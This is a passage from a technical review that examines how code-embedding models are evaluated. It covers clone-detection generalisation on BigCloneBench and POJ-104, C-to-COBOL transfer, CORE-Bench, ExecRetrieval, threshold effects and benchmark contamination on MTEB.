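Sonnekalb and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the usual small version of BigCloneBench and then tested it on the rest of the full collection. F1 fell from 94.40 to 68.34 on pairs of methods that were not in the training or validation data, and to 48.97 on pairs from new functionalities. Recall was 52.41% in the first case and 32.67% in the second, while precision stayed near 98%.

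The high precision means little, because 96.9% of the labelled pairs in the full collection are clones. If the two test sets have about the same share of clones, CodeBERT flags 52% of clones and 30% of non-clones when only the methods are new. When the functionalities are new as well, it flags 33% of clones and 23% of non-clones, which is not much better than flagging pairs at random.

Sonnekalb and colleagues could recover only about 60% of the functionality labels in the training data, so some of the supposedly new functionalities in this test may also appear there. The test also uses a different kind of non-clone. In the full collection, each non-clone pairs an example implementation with a method that the judges rejected for the same functionality. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul found that the smaller version adds pairs of methods from different functionalities. In the non-clones they checked,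 one method for downloading from the web was paired with methods from all the other original functionalities. Training on such pairs rewards a model for telling a dozen functionalities apart, which is of little use for deciding whether a method found by keyword search really copies a file.

(By Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul's count, about a third of the pairs in the smaller version are clones, not the two thirds that Sonnekalb and colleagues give. This fits better with Li and colleagues' frozen scores.)

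### Six models on unseen functionality

Kitsios and colleagues tested three detectors trained for the task. CodeBERT processes code as text. ASTNN cuts a program's syntax tree into smaller trees and encodes them with a recurrent network. CodeGrid places the token vectors on a grid that preserves the code's layout, then processes the grid like an image.

File copying made up 60% of the BigCloneBench sample used in earlier papers, so they drew a new one with 100 clones and 100 non-clones for each of 23 functionalities. They then trained on 22 functionalities and tested on the remaining one, repeating this for all 23. They also trained on BigCloneBench and tested on SemanticCloneBench, and did the reverse. SemanticCloneBench is built from Stack Overflow answers, with answers to the same question paired as clones and answers to different questions paired as non-clones.

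The table shows F1 in per cent, with accuracy in brackets. The scores on seen functionality come from earlier papers. The contrastive versions replace the detector's final classifier.

| Detector | Seen functionality | One functionality held out | Trained on BigCloneBench, tested on SemanticCloneBench | Trained on SemanticCloneBench, tested on BigCloneBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 95.0 | 85.5 (82.3) | 65.7 (49.8) | 63.2 (50.9) |
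| CodeBERT, contrastive | – | 85.7 (82.6) | 84.1 (84.8) | 67.6 (67.1) |
| ASTNN | 93.8 | 77.3 (70.8) | 65.2 (48.7) | 42.7 (51.0) |
| ASTNN, contrastive | – | 73.6 (70.6) | 70.7 (62.3) | 68.3 (58.2) |
| CodeGrid | 97.8 | 66.7 (56.0) | 63.8 (51.0) | 49.8 (52.1) |
| CodeGrid, contrastive | – | 75.6 (70.3) | 64.4 (51.3) | 67.2 (64.0) |

Kitsios and colleagues report that F1 dropped by up to 48 points and by 31 on average, but the largest drop in their table is 51.1 points, for ASTNN. The average combines a 19-point drop when one functionality was held out and a 37-point drop when the training and test data came from different collections.

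F1 overstates the worst results. Half the pairs in these tests are clones, so always answering "clone" would give an F1 of 66.7. All three ordinary detectors scored below that when tested on a different collection from the one they were trained on, and their accuracies of 48.7% to 52.1% were about what guessing would give. CodeBERT labelled nearly every pair a clone. (Its precision and recall seem to be swapped in the published table, since only a recall of 96.1% and a precision of 49.9% fit its accuracy of 49.8%.) With one functionality held out of training, however, CodeBERT still classified 82.3% of pairs correctly, so it had learned something that applied beyond the functionalities it was trained on.

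The new sample does not explain the drops. When Kitsios and colleagues split it at random, the three detectors scored 94.0, 97.8 and 92.5, about as high as in the original papers. Testing detectors on a different collection is a less precise way to measure the effect of new functionality, because the style of the code and the meaning of "clone" may also change.

They also tested three generative models from 2024 and early 2025: Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, GPT-4o, and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each prompt contained a definition of a clone, one clone pair, one non-clone pair and the pair to classify. In the "seen" condition, the example clones had the same functionality as the pair to classify. Using examples with a different functionality lowered F1 from 63 to 61 for Llama, from 64 to 59 for GPT-4o and from 70 to 68 for the DeepSeek model, an average drop of 3 points.

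Kitsios and colleagues conclude that the generative models generalise better. But these models started about 25 to 35 points lower, so their scores had much less room to fall. No one trained their weights for the test either, so the drop in their scores measures how much one example helps, not whether training carries over. They scored much higher on the POJ-104 pairs, with F1 scores of 95 to 99, although they may have memorised some of those programs.

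### Changing the readout

For the contrastive versions, Kitsios and colleagues embedded each program separately and trained on the distance d between the two embeddings. A clone pair adds d² to the loss, and a non-clone pair adds max(0, m − d)², where m is a margin. With their best margin, 0.5, a pair at distance 0.2 adds 0.04 if it is a clone pair and 0.09 if it is not. A non-clone pair more than 0.5 apart adds nothing. At test time, the detector classifies a pair as a clone if the cosine similarity of the embeddings is at least 0.5.

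This raised F1 by about 9 points on average over the nine comparisons, and by nearly 26 in the best case. When one functionality was held out, only CodeGrid improved significantly. The equivalent for the generative models was a prompt whose clone and non-clone examples shared one program, to highlight what distinguished them. This prompt raised F1 on unseen functionality by 5 points for Llama and 3 for GPT-4o, but did not change it significantly for the DeepSeek model.

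CodeBERT's result is the most informative about pretraining because Kitsios and colleagues trained only its last layer, so most of the encoder was the same in both versions. After training on the same BigCloneBench pairs, the ordinary version classified 49.8% of the SemanticCloneBench pairs correctly and the contrastive version 84.8%. The pretrained encoder therefore already had the information needed for new functionalities, and the contrastive version's different readout and loss made it usable.

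The comparison does not fully isolate the readout, because the ordinary version reads both programs as one sequence and produces a single vector for the pair, while the contrastive version reads them one at a time. Answers to different Stack Overflow questions also tend to differ in topic and names, so reaching 84.8% might not take much knowledge of what programs do. Comparing the fully frozen encoder's embeddings on the same pairs would show how much of the 84.8% came from training. ASTNN and CodeGrid are not pretrained Transformer encoders, so six of the nine drops are not evidence of what models learn from code pretraining.

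A badly placed threshold can also cause a large drop in score even when the embeddings are fine. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul took the best threshold for the frozen jina-code-embeddings-1.5B on BigCloneBench, 0.19, and applied it to other collections. On programs from the Google Code Jam contest, the Matthews correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.94 at that collection's own best threshold. On a set of programs altered by automatic tools, it was 0.36 instead of 1.00. The AUC was 0.99 on the first collection and 1.00 on the second, so the embeddings ranked the pairs almost perfectly and the drop came only from the threshold.

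Frozen encoders can evidently detect clones of unseen functionality. All seven recent encoders that Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul tested had an AUC of at least 0.995 on POJ-104 and 0.997 on pairs from CodeNet, though some may have been pretrained on these programs.

### What BigCloneBench labels reward

The same encoders reached an AUC of only 0.73 to 0.81 on BigCloneBench, whose labels are a poor guide to whether two methods do the same thing. From a sample of 406 pairs, Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul estimated that 93.9% of the pairs in its largest clone category are mislabelled. They judged every sampled pair independently and called two methods similar only if they shared their main purpose. After discussing their disagreements, they accepted as similar 10 of 211 pairs for copying files, 9 of 37 for secure hashing and none of 44 for zipping files. Some labels were wrong by any definition. For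 example, one of two methods labelled as transposing a matrix computes distances between points, and the other generates a random graph.

The estimate depends on the "main purpose" rule, and the judges were the benchmark's critics. But it falls only to 84.4% if every pair they first disagreed on is counted as a true clone. They also gave the pairs to GPT-4o without the labels or the rule, and its answers matched their final judgement on 394 of the 406. This support is weaker than 394 of 406 suggests, because answering "not similar" every time would have matched 379.

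Wrong labels can lower a detector's score even when its answers are correct. The contrastive version of ASTNN scored lower than the ordinary one when one functionality was held out, so Kitsios and colleagues examined its mistakes on file copying. It missed 37 labelled clones that the ordinary version caught, but 33 of those were not clones if copying files must be the main purpose of both methods. In one pair, the second method also imported a security certificate. Some of the measured drop on unseen functionality may therefore be correct rejections, as Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul also point out.

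The labels are unlikely to explain all of it. Kitsios and colleagues repeated the transfer tests with POJ-104 pairs instead of BigCloneBench, because solutions to the same exercise share their main purpose. The pattern was much the same as before. CodeBERT trained on those pairs classified 56.6% of the SemanticCloneBench pairs correctly with its ordinary classifier and 79.0% with the contrastive one.

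Detectors can also score well on seen functionality by relying on identifier names. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul describe a 2022 study by Yu and colleagues in which a linear model that matched only identifier names scored about as well on BigCloneBench as ASTNN and two other neural detectors. Replacing the names with neutral ones lowered the neural detectors' F1 scores by 16 to 27%. BigCloneBench encourages this shortcut because its builders found candidates for file copying by searching for terms such as "FileUtils.copyFile" and "transferFrom", which makes those names good signs of the functionality. Learning a list of such names doesn't help a detector with a new functionality that uses other names, but learning to check whether two programs share unusual names would still help. This may partly explain why CodeBERT kept an accuracy of 82.3%.

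Yu and colleagues' results rely on the same doubtful labels, so they are better evidence of how to score well on BigCloneBench than of how the detectors would perform on true clones.

### From C to COBOL

Testing an encoder on a programming language it was not fine-tuned on removes many of the names and keywords it could have learned from the labels. In *Neuro-Symbolic Zero-Shot Code Cloning with Cross-Language Intermediate Representation*, Hasija, Pradhan and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned UniXcoder on C programs and tested it on COBOL, an old business language with little labelled data. The training set had nearly 200,000 CodeNet programs for 1,436 problems, and none of those problems appeared in the COBOL tests.

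One COBOL test has 276 programs, three for each problem, and the other has 58, two for each problem. The C tests have 8,700 and 1,100 programs. The table shows MAP@R in per cent.

| Encoder | COBOL, 276 programs | COBOL, 58 programs | C, 8,700 programs | C, 1,100 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.54 | 1.72 | 0.19 | 1.23 |
| UniXcoder, pretrained only | 35.34 | 53.45 | 27.63 | 46.78 |
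| UniXcoder, fine-tuned on C code | 36.87 | 62.07 | 32.91 | 52.94 |
| UniXcoder, fine-tuned on C syntax trees | 48.19 | 77.59 | 64.75 | 89.12 |
| New Transformer, trained on C syntax trees | 15.40 | 22.41 | 31.05 | 40.55 |

Fine-tuning on ordinary C code raised the COBOL scores by only 1.53 and 8.62 points. The larger gain is five programs out of 58. Hasija and colleagues conclude that the model fine-tuned on C code doesn't generalise to COBOL. But the same training raised the C scores by 5.28 and 6.16 points, so there was little improvement to carry over.

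The training may have been a poor match for the test, because Hasija and colleagues trained UniXcoder to classify code pairs as clones or non-clones but scored it on retrieval. They may also have tested every model on syntax trees, which would put a model trained on plain code at a disadvantage in both languages.

For the syntax-tree version, they converted programs in both languages to a common format, replacing names with generic ones and C commands with COBOL equivalents, such as "printf" with "DISPLAY". Fine-tuning on C programs in this format raised scores by 37.12 and 42.34 points on the C tests, and by 12.85 and 24.14 on the COBOL tests. Roughly a third to a half of the gain carried over, though the tests are too different for an exact comparison. It carried over because the conversion had already removed much of the difference between the languages, so the transfer wasn't due to the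 encoder alone.

The new Transformer in the table's last row helps separate the effect of pretraining from that of the labels, because it had no pretraining on other code. Hasija and colleagues trained it first to reconstruct the C trees and then contrastively on the same problems. On the larger COBOL test, it scored about 33 points below the fine-tuned UniXcoder and about 20 below UniXcoder without fine-tuning. The training methods differed, so not all of the gap is due to pretraining, but UniXcoder's pretraining apparently supplied something useful for COBOL that the labelled C programs alone did not.

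### Better at finding edits, worse at ordinary search

The gain from fine-tuning an encoder can carry over to new data of the same kind while the encoder gets worse at other tasks. *CORE-Bench*, published in June 2026, compares ordinary code retrieval with the searches a coding agent makes. Its first level collects existing tests, such as matching descriptions to functions. In the second, the query is a bug report or other change request, and the encoder must find the parts of a repository that developers edited in response. The third adds other code and documents that help make the change.

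The benchmark's developers fine-tuned the Qwen3-Embedding models on 53,301 pull requests (proposed changes to a repository) from 628 repositories. Each pull request's description served as a query, and the code it edited served as the correct answers. The wrong answers came from the same repository. None of the training repositories were in the collections used for the second and third levels.

The table shows NDCG@10, which is higher when right answers are nearer the top of the list. A right answer at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1), so it adds 1 in first place, 0.63 in second and 0.29 in tenth. The score is the total as a percentage of the best possible total.

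| Encoder | Ordinary retrieval, before → after | Finding edits, before → after | Wider context, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 66.9 → 58.1 | 17.0 → 26.5 | 32.6 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 72.7 → 59.8 | 18.3 → 30.3 | 32.8 → 49.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 71.7 → 63.0 | 20.3 → 32.8 | 34.4 → 50.2 |

The gain carries over to new repositories, where the smallest model after training finds edits better than the largest one did before training. Scores on ordinary retrieval fell at every model size. The 8B model's score fell from 39.8 to 24.4 on CosQA's web queries, but only from 94.1 to 89.5 on matching contest programs across languages. The benchmark's developers suggest that training on pull requests shifts a model towards code that needs changing rather than simply strengthening general code search.

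Such a shift could be specialisation, in which the encoder keeps the information it used for ordinary search but gives it less weight, or loss of that information. Suppose an embedding has one coordinate, t, for what the code does and another, c, for which part of a system it affects. Training might turn (2t, c) into (t, 2c) or into (0, 2c). Ordinary cosine search gets worse either way, but rescaling can restore the first embedding, while t can't be recovered from the second. Real networks can also fall between these two cases, for example if full fine-tuning distorts features for inputs unlike the training data.

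The 8B model's recall, the share of right answers in its top 100, fell only from 96.9% to 92.5% on ordinary retrieval, which suggests that most right answers moved down the list but stayed in the top 100. The drop on CosQA, from 97.6% to 79.4%, looks more like damage.

A trained readout would be a better test. One could freeze the 8B model before and after the pull-request training, train the same kind of linear map on each version with the same ordinary search pairs, and compare them on new queries. Equal scores would point to specialisation, because the fine-tuned model would still hold the information in an equally usable form. If the fine-tuned model still scored lower, that would show that fine-tuning had made the information harder to extract, though a more flexible readout might recover it.

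Retraining the fine-tuned model on ordinary search pairs would show how much of its earlier learning survived. If a few hundred pairs brought it back to 71.7, while the generator it was built from needed many thousands to reach that score, most of the earlier learning must have survived. The score for finding edits should then be measured again, since it might fall back to 20.3. Training on both kinds of query from the start would show whether one set of weights can reach both 71.7 and 32.8. If it can, the trade-off came from the choice of training data, not from a limit of the encoder.

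## Whether code benchmarks test representation or adaptation

In *CORE-Bench*, training on pull requests made the Qwen3 embedders better at finding edits and worse at ordinary search. No single score can therefore measure how good such an encoder is, and the better choice between frozen and fine-tuned scoring depends on the encoder's intended use.

### Matching the score to the use

Frozen scoring matches the conditions in a search engine that uses an embedding model without further training. If the engine's developers have no labelled queries from their own users, a fine-tuned score measures a system they will never build.

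*Beyond Retrieval* makes a good case for this kind of test, because anyone choosing a search model needs to know its results, regardless of what the vectors represent. Its developers rewrote contest problems from 2024 and 2025 to make them harder to recognise, had two language models write solutions in five programming languages, and ran every solution against tests. Failed solutions stay among the candidates but do not count as right answers. When the query was a program and the right answers were solutions in other languages, a Jina code embedder with 0.5 billion parameters scored 0.677 in NDCG@10 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the general-purpose Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored 0.320. All eleven embedders scored close to zero on short keyword queries, which most resemble what programmers type.

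A frozen score still needs a fair comparison with plain text search. Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, compared thirteen embedders with BM25, a standard formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives rare words more weight. The task was to find the source files that developers had edited in response to a request. When both methods searched 1,000-character chunks, a small Jina code embedder led BM25 by 0.121 in NDCG@10 on issues from ten Python projects. Letting BM25 search whole files cut the lead to 0.034, too little to distinguish from zero. Counting edited test files as right answers raised it again, to 0.165. When a language model added likely function and file names to the queries, BM25 reached 0.613, ahead of the embedder's 0.532 on the original queries. (The embedder gained much less from the same additions.)

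Fine-tuned scores are useful to a team that has labelled data and wants a model to train further, for instance to find clones in its own repositories. Frozen scores can mislead such a team. For example, BGE-M3 scores higher than UniXcoder on POJ-104 before fine-tuning but lower afterwards. One solution is to publish both kinds of score. *CodeXEmbed* (2024) reports results on *CoIR* (2024), a collection of ten code-retrieval data sets, separately for models trained only on general data and models also trained on CoIR's training sets.

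Besides the representation, the zero-shot score depends on how well cosine similarity suits the vectors, and the fine-tuned score depends on the labels. Li and colleagues think neither score is very informative on POJ-104 because its test programs are easy to tell apart, which they infer from the gap between the two scores.

### From a large gain to an easy test

Their argument has two premises and a conclusion.

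1. Frozen encoders do badly on BigCloneBench and POJ-104.
2. Encoders do well on them after fine-tuning.
3. Therefore, the data sets are too simple to test whether embeddings capture what code does.

Both premises are true of CodeBERT but less true of other encoders, since OpenAI's ada-002 scores higher on POJ-104 without fine-tuning than BGE-M3 does with it.

Even if every encoder behaved like CodeBERT, a large gain from fine-tuning would not show that the test is simple, because informative labels can also produce a large gain. POJ-104 has 500 solutions to each of 64 training problems, so its labels identify almost eight million pairs of programs that solve the same problem. The programs in a pair can differ in names, layout and method, and training on them teaches an encoder to ignore those differences. If the frozen vectors emphasise such differences, training can raise the score greatly,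 whether or not the task is simple.

In Whitney and colleagues' hidden-string task, the right algorithm improves from guessing to near-perfect accuracy within about thirty examples, and all of that gain comes from the information in the labels. But a linear probe usually cannot learn the same task, so it is not simple for every readout.

Poor frozen scores are, if anything, evidence against a test being simple. If all the solutions to a problem shared an unusual word, the test would be trivial, so many frozen encoders would already do well and fine-tuning would add little.

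Showing that a benchmark is simple requires evidence other than the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned scores. For example, a classifier that only counts words might score well, or a model might need only three or four training problems to do so. Researchers could also remove something the task should require. If shuffling the lines of every program barely lowered the scores, the test would not depend on the order in which programs do things.

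Three methods without code-specific pretraining score between 46 and 77 on POJ-104: Aroma, Shi and colleagues' linear map on what was probably an untrained network, and fine-tuned RoBERTa. A method can evidently get much of the score without representing code well, though all three fall well short of fine-tuned UniXcoder's 90.64.

Li and colleagues make a better argument later in the paper, where they report that the frozen embedder bge-en-icl scores 90.76 on POJ-104. If contamination does not explain that score, the benchmark leaves little room to distinguish the best embedders. That would justify building a harder test, but it would not mean that POJ-104 was simple for the encoders of 2020.

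### Look-alike programs and a borrowed threshold

Li and colleagues built a harder test. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write variants of POJ-104 programs, some that behaved the same as the original and some that behaved differently. A variant counted as behaving the same if it passed the exercise's test, and as behaving differently if it ran on the test's input but gave a different output. Two reviewers checked a fifth of the accepted variants by hand.

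The researchers measured resemblance with CodeBLEU, a score that combines shared token sequences with similarities in syntax and data flow. They set the threshold between similar and dissimilar code at 0.4, the value that best matched human judgements of 100 variants.

The table shows the share of pairs that BGE-M3 classified correctly, with a cosine threshold of 0.6 for calling two programs equivalent.

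| Pair | Test pairs | Frozen | Trained on POJ-104 | Trained on generated programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, similar code | 538 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Same behaviour, dissimilar code | 533 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Different behaviour, dissimilar code | 548 | 0.038 | 0.296 | 0.845 |
| Different behaviour, similar code | 813 | 0.003 | 0.149 | 0.743 |

(The paper calls these F1 scores, but they fit plain shares of correct answers. The 0.149, for instance, is 121 of 813 pairs.)

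After training on POJ-104, BGE-M3 still mistakes 85% of the look-alikes in the last row for equivalents. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of POJ-104's limited diversity. The frozen bge-en-icl, which scored 90.76 on POJ-104, scores 0.029 on the look-alikes. That score is consistent with an F1 for the answer "different" with 12 of the 813 pairs right. Accuracy would then be only 1.5%.

The threshold may be responsible for much of this. Li and colleagues took 0.6 from BigCloneBench, where it was BGE-M3's best threshold. On the generated programs, it is so low that the frozen model labels nearly all pairs equivalent, including 96% of those that differ in both code and behaviour. Its accuracy across all pairs is 45.0%, compared with 44.0% for labelling every pair equivalent.

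These results do not show whether equivalent pairs have higher cosines than look-alikes. If every equivalent pair were above 0.9 and every other pair between 0.7 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.6 would produce ones in the top two rows and zeros in the bottom two, while a threshold of 0.85 would classify every pair correctly. Training on POJ-104 can also change the range of cosines, so 0.6 is no better justified for the trained model. The paper does not state a threshold for bge-en-icl. That model's score of 90.76 on POJ-104 depends only on the order of the candidates, so the contrast with 0.029 reflects both harder programs and a different kind of measure.

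In one experiment, Li and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Training on the generated programs improved bge-en-icl's accuracy at every threshold. But steps of 0.1 are too coarse for an encoder whose cosines all lie close together. Suppose every equivalent pair had a cosine of 0.88 and every non-equivalent pair 0.82. The AUC would be 1, but accuracy would be 44% at thresholds from 0.1 to 0.8 and 56% at 0.9.

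A similar set of variants, based on the Python tasks in the HumanEval benchmark, is more informative because its pairs fall on both sides of the threshold. Frozen bge-en-icl classified about 90% of the equivalent pairs as equivalent, compared with 61% of the pairs with similar code but different behaviour and 59% of the pairs that differed in both. Its cosines therefore reflect behaviour to some extent. Among the pairs with different behaviour, similar code made almost no difference, perhaps because the language models had derived both kinds of variant from the same originals.

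The last column of the BGE-M3 table shows that after training on 6,203 generated examples, the model still places every equivalent pair above 0.6 and now places 74% of the look-alikes below it, so it does separate most of them. The paper does not say whether the test variants come from exercises that were absent from training, so this ability may not extend to new exercises. The result also shows a flaw in the original inference. BGE-M3 does badly on the generated set when frozen and well after training, so by the same reasoning the new test would also be too simple.

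### A correct program among its buggy copies

A ranking test avoids the threshold problem. *EXECRETRIEVAL* (Kapoor and Khan, 2026) builds one from 939 Python tasks. Each task has an English description, a correct function and, in all but one case, four copies of the function, each with one deliberate bug, such as "<" changed to "<=". The median bug changes a single character. GPT-5.4 wrote nearly all of the functions, bugs and tests. Every correct function passes all its tests, and every buggy copy fails at least one.

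The embedders search all 4,694 functions at once. Google's Gemini Embedding 2, the best of 23 frozen configurations, put a correct function in the top ten for every description but ranked one first for only 33.1%. For 624 of the other 628 descriptions, the top result was a buggy copy of the right function.

Kapoor and Khan also removed some of the buggy copies to see how much they mattered. The table gives the share of descriptions for which a correct function ranked first. The last row gives the share for an embedder that would always find the right group of functions but order them at random.

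| Buggy copies kept per task | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 0.993 | 0.678 | 0.507 | 0.402 | 0.331 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 0.976 | 0.613 | 0.409 | 0.290 | 0.214 |
| Random order within the group | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.200 |

Finding the right kind of function is almost solved on this test. It takes more than matching words, since BM25 put a correct function in the top ten for only 42.2% of descriptions. Choosing the correct version is much harder, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B barely beats random ordering at it.

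Eighteen of the 23 configurations score below 0.20 with all the copies present, and several score below 0.08. Yet across the embedders, a buggy copy was at least as close to the description as the correct function in only 44.3% of comparisons. The scores can be this low because the correct function has to beat all four copies. If each bug were independently as likely to move the embedding towards the description as away from it, the correct function would come first only one time in 16, or 6.25%. The low scores are roughly what one would expect if bugs moved the vectors in directions that have little to do with correctness.

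Larger bugs were no easier to detect. The share of buggy copies at least as close as the correct function stayed between 39.5% and 47.5% whether the edit changed one character or more than twenty. In a smaller test with four embedders, putting four bugs into one function made no significant difference.

*Beyond Retrieval* shows a similar pattern with failed solutions that had no planted bugs. In its code-to-code task, Gemini Embedding 2 had a recall@10 of 1.000 but an NDCG@10 of only 0.698, so it placed the correct solutions in the top ten but didn't always rank them first.

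These results support the claim Li and colleagues wanted to make about POJ-104 without relying on the gap. The wrong answers in POJ-104 are solutions to other exercises. Kapoor and Khan point out that in existing retrieval benchmarks, a system that recognises only the topic can score as well as one that recognises correct behaviour if the candidates include no near-copies. A high POJ-104 score is therefore evidence that an encoder can identify which exercise a program addresses, but not that it can detect whether the program works.

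ExecRetrieval is weaker evidence about what the embeddings contain. A buggy copy normally has a different vector from the original, so a trained readout might be able to tell which is correct, but Kapoor and Khan did not train one. Troshin and Chirkova's probe for correct programs did little better than counting words, which suggests that the task would be difficult, but they tested older encoders. Kapoor and Khan interpret their result as a measure of how much checking a search system leaves to later stages, such as running tests. Nobody has measured how often searches of real repositories involve choosing between correct code and a buggy copy.

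### Embedders that have trained on the benchmark

The frozen score is a useful baseline only if the encoder has not been trained on the task, and developers of current embedders often train on it. Jina AI's *Jina Code Embeddings* (2025) lists among its training data CodeSearchNet and the training sets of the code tasks in MTEB (Massive Text Embedding Benchmark), a public leaderboard for embedding models. The two Jina models average 78.7 and 78.9 on MTEB's code tasks. These scores come from comparing embeddings directly, with no further training, but on the tasks whose training sets Jina AI used, they are in effect fine-tuned scores.

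By contrast, *Granite Embedding R2 Models* (2025) reports CoIR results for embedders trained without any CoIR data, "unlike other models". The larger of its two new models averages 54.8. A leaderboard that lists both kinds of result as frozen scores favours developers who trained on the benchmark and shows little about what general pretraining achieved.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe a way to disclose this overlap. The leaderboard gives each model a zero-shot score,

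z = 1 − n_train / n_total,

where n_total is the number of data sets in the benchmark and n_train is the number whose training data the model used. A model trained on two of twenty data sets has z = 0.90. The text embedder e5-mistral-7b-instruct has z = 0.95 on the English benchmark. This z measures how much of the benchmark is new to the model, unlike the zero-shot scores in earlier sections, which measure performance.

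MTEB's maintainers at first showed only models with z = 1 or unknown training data. Users objected that this hid strong models whose developers had been honest about their training data, while models with undisclosed data stayed visible. The maintainers dropped the filter and now give users more detailed information. Chung and colleagues report that the highest-ranking models on the older English leaderboard got their scores by training on benchmark tasks.

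Counting data sets is also a crude measure of overlap, because the sets may be related. *Beyond Retrieval* finds that CodeSearchNet and data sets derived from it make up over 85% of CoIR's searchable material. If CodeSearchNet counts as one data set, an embedder trained on it could have z = 0.90 on CoIR's ten sets even though most of the material is related to its training data.

It is hard to say how much such training inflates scores. In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model paraphrase, shorten, expand and translate benchmark texts, then measured how far embedders' scores fell. On the English data, scores fell by an average of 8.84 points for the 157 combinations of model and data set that MTEB's records mark as zero-shot, and by 8.35 points for the 33 with known overlap. Overlap was unknown for another 19. If the embedders had mainly learned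 the wording of their training sets, one would expect larger falls where there was overlap.

This does not show that the overlap is harmless. Training on a task could raise an embedder's scores on the original and rewritten texts equally, leaving the drop between them unchanged. The groups also contain different models and data sets, the records cover only documented overlap, and HTEB tests text rather than code.

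To look for contamination, Xue and colleagues compared pull requests from 2022 and 2026 in 11 further Python repositories. If exposure during training had helped the embedder, its lead over BM25 should have been smaller on the new requests, but it was not. With so few repositories, the comparison could have missed a modest effect.

Researchers can also search for text shared between training and test data. *Natural Language Code Retrieval for 1C:Enterprise* (2026) reports no identical pairs of question and code across the two. A stricter check for shared sequences of 13 words flagged 22.83% of one test set, mostly because of overlap in the code. The exact matches between questions were all short, generic titles such as "Copy an array", so the training data does not necessarily reveal the answer to a flagged item.

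The cleanest solution is to test on data that developers cannot train on. InfoQ (2025) reported that Hugging Face had introduced RTEB, a retrieval benchmark with both open and private data sets, for this reason. But according to MTEB's *RTEB Multilingual* page, the leaderboard has temporarily removed its column for private results. Without private data, a study can use a new collection or at least state, for each test, whether the encoder was trained on that test's training set, on related data or, as far as anyone knows, on neither.

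### Measurements to report together

A frozen score and a fine-tuned score are not enough to distinguish what pretraining encoded in the vectors from what the labels added. A study can separate the two much better by reporting six measurements on the same programs with the same metric. The table lists these measurements, with published values for two cases. The POJ-104 scores are percentages, and the ExecRetrieval scores are the share of descriptions for which a correct function ranked first.

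| Measurement | What to state with it | UniXcoder on POJ-104 | Gemini Embedding 2 on ExecRetrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | Number of candidates and right answers | 0.23 | 0.20 within the group of five |
| Frozen score | Layer, pooling, instructions and training overlap | 29.9 | 0.331 |
| Linear readout on frozen vectors | Number of labels | 73.25 | Not reported |
| Fine-tuned score | Readout and number of labels | 90.64 | Not reported |
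| Text-only or untrained control | Same labels and readout where possible | 46.10 (probably untrained network, linear map) | 0.058 (BM25) |
| Score on unseen problems | How the problems were divided | The test problems are all unseen | No training, so no split |

Comparing the linear readout's score with that of the same readout on an untrained network shows how much pretraining helped, as in Shi and colleagues' test. Subtracting the linear readout's score from the fine-tuned score shows how much changing the encoder's weights adds. The UniXcoder scores come from different laboratories, so the differences between them are only rough estimates.

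A text-only control shows how much of the score can come from shared words alone. If a study has room for only one control, an untrained network is better for a claim about pretraining, and word counts or BM25 are better for a claim that the test requires understanding code.

To measure performance on unseen problems, the study should split the data by problem, as in POJ-104, and if possible test again on another website or programming language. For clone detection, it should report AUC as well as F1, so that a badly placed threshold is not mistaken for a failure to generalise. Reporting the linear and fine-tuned scores for different numbers of training problems would also show how quickly each encoder learns.

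The most useful addition to ExecRetrieval would be a linear map trained on some of the tasks and tested on the rest, with an untrained network as the control. This would show whether a linear map can recover information about correctness that cosine similarity misses.
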